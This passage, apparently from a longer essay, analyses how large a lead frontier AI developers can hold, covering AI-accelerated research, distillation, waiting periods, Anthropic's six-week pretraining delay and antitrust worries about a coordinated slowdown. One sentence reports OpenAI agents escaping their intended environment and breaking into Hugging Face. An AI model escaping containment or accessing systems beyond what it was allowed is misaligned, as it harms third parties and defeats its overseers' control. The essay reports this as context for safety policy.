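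Critics answered, as Hanson had, that a secretive project gives up revenue it could spend on further development. If AI made the economy grow very fast, investors who backed a project that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with those who backed its competitors. Kokotajlo agreed that this was true in the long run but thought a few years of funding might be enough.

Developers now earn money by selling a model's answers while keeping its weights and training methods private, much as Google sells advertising beside search results without publishing its ranking software. But competitors can train their own models on those answers.

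Followers might overtake the leader by pooling their discoveries, but Kokotajlo argued that a large coalition would find it hard to keep secrets from the leader, who could use its work without contributing to it. He also observed that the second to tenth most powerful countries could defeat the most powerful one if they united, but rarely do. Chinese developers resemble such a coalition in some ways, since they publish much of their work and build on one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic can read the same papers, but publish much less themselves.

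A slower team could catch up faster by stealing the leader's software than by doing its own research. One objection was that the team might need more than a few months to learn to use the software as well as its makers, and the leader would have moved on by then. But AI that speeds up research might also speed up learning from stolen code.

Other critics objected to measuring a lead in years of technology. If the Germany of 1939 had been moved to the world of 1910, it could not have found enough fuel, steel or munitions. The United States was roughly thirty years ahead of Afghanistan in weapons when it invaded in 2001, but it still failed politically. Both cases suggest that a lead in technology is not decisive by itself, and for AI the obvious equivalent of fuel is chips.

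The thirty-year figure also applies to large countries, and a company starts out much smaller. A project spending $1 billion a year is about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double 17 times to match it. Anthropic's revenue in late 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, which would still have to double almost eleven times if world output is about $120 trillion. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico with a tiny fraction of its people and wealth. He later wrote that his original argument had "made a big mistake", and he never published the improved version he had planned.

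His yardstick still helps show how much depends on speed. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of 6 to 12 months would match thirty years of the Industrial Revolution if progress were 30 to 60 times as fast, and a three-month lead would if progress were 120 times as fast. The world economy was growing much more slowly than that in 2026, but AI research had begun to accelerate.

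### What could widen a lead in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He saw this across the industry. If it speeds up all the leading laboratories equally, the leader stays the same number of months ahead, but each of those months represents more progress.

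The gap grows further if the leader's AI is also better at research. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and its AI makes its research three times as fast, while the second project's weaker AI makes its research 2.5 times as fast. After a year, the leader has made the progress that would have taken 36 months at the old pace, and the second project has made 30 months' worth. The gap has grown from three months of progress at the old pace to nine. But the leader now makes that much progress in three months, so it passed the second project's current level only three months ago. Comparisons that express the lead in calendar months, as Epoch AI's do, would show no change.

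Having the newest model for research may give a developer only a limited advantage. Amodei had proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the effect of waiting with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect was limited because researchers could keep using the best model already in use, which was only slightly worse.

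Gould and Bostock were studying a safety rule, but a rival whose own research AI is always 60 days out of date is in much the same position. If their estimate is right, such a rival would finish about four months behind an otherwise equal leader, twice the original lag. The extra delay could matter a great deal near the end of a race, but the rival would still be a close competitor.

Unreleased models could add to this effect, because only a developer's own researchers benefit from a model before it goes on sale. Public rankings leave these models out, so they can understate a lead, as they did in the months before OpenAI released GPT-4. But holding a model back is costly, because developers recover much of the training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. A company that depends on those sales cannot keep its best model secret for long unless investors pay for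 the delay.

Followers' dependence on the leaders' outputs could widen the gap only if followers lost access to those outputs. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Chinese companies were already falling behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had made distillation much harder. The measured lags do not clearly support this, since the best open-weight model's lag in cyber skills in October 2026 was no greater than Chinese models' average lag on general tests since 2023.

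AI-assisted research is the most likely of these possible causes to produce a lasting lead, because each improvement helps produce the next. Withholding models and blocking distillation matter mainly because they keep that advantage from spreading to rivals.

### The 2026 debate about slowing down

The debate over slowing AI development is a practical test of how freely a leader can act when it has competitors. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. It described intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each gains by refusing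 to. It also reported fears that China would take the lead if American laboratories slowed down alone.

Despite the competitive pressure, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped from their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

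Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining moved from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay very substantial in such a close race. If the nearest American rival is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half of Anthropic's lead.

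In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader uses its whole advantage for safety. The delay fits this model less well than it appears to, because Anthropic probably gave up much less than six weeks of progress. Pretraining is just one part of the work, and the company's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. A reader of StanislavKrym's post also wondered whether Anthropic would use the time and chips for post-training, as it might have done anyway.

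Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Lifland expects this promise to have more effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four if the company kept it throughout a takeoff. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even with six more generations of models, which he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only twelve weeks.

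These small numbers fit a leader with little time to spare, but they are weak evidence, because Anthropic may have preferred to keep going even with time to spare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. On either view, close rivals limit what one company or country can do alone.

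A leader can also influence how hard its rivals compete. Amodei argues that being ahead helps Anthropic persuade others to adopt better safety practices, though he admits that it also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this tradeoff is worthwhile, since Anthropic's race towards superintelligence encourages others to race too. If Mowshowitz is right, a large lead might shrink partly because it frightens competitors into spending more.

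### Would a coordinated slowdown protect the leaders?

In September, OpenAI revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) calls these three companies the dominant model builders. An agreement between them to slow down could break American competition law, which restricts agreements to limit output. Amodei therefore asked the government to arrange or permit such cooperation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, did not expect to need an exemption and pointed out that airlines already share safety information legally.

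Critics suspected that the leaders wanted to protect their position. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, quotes Cohere's Aidan Gomez, who called the plan "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for barriers against new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the exemption request as "a ruse". Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports the fear that a slowdown would consolidate the leaders' power just as many others were trying to catch up.

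Gomez runs a competing company, so he has his own interest, but the leaders have been open about theirs. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or America's lead.

Whether a slowdown would have this effect depends on which companies it covers. If only the most capable developers had to wait before using new models, everyone else could keep working and the gap would shrink. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would require outside audits of only the top laboratories. But requiring expensive tests from all developers would hurt small companies most, because they have less revenue to pay for them.

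A speed limit at the frontier could also preserve the current ranking of companies without excluding anyone. Followers would catch up until they reached the level where the limit applied, and would then have to move at the same pace as the companies they were trying to overtake. Those that rely on distillation might slow down even earlier, because the leaders would release fewer new models for them to copy.
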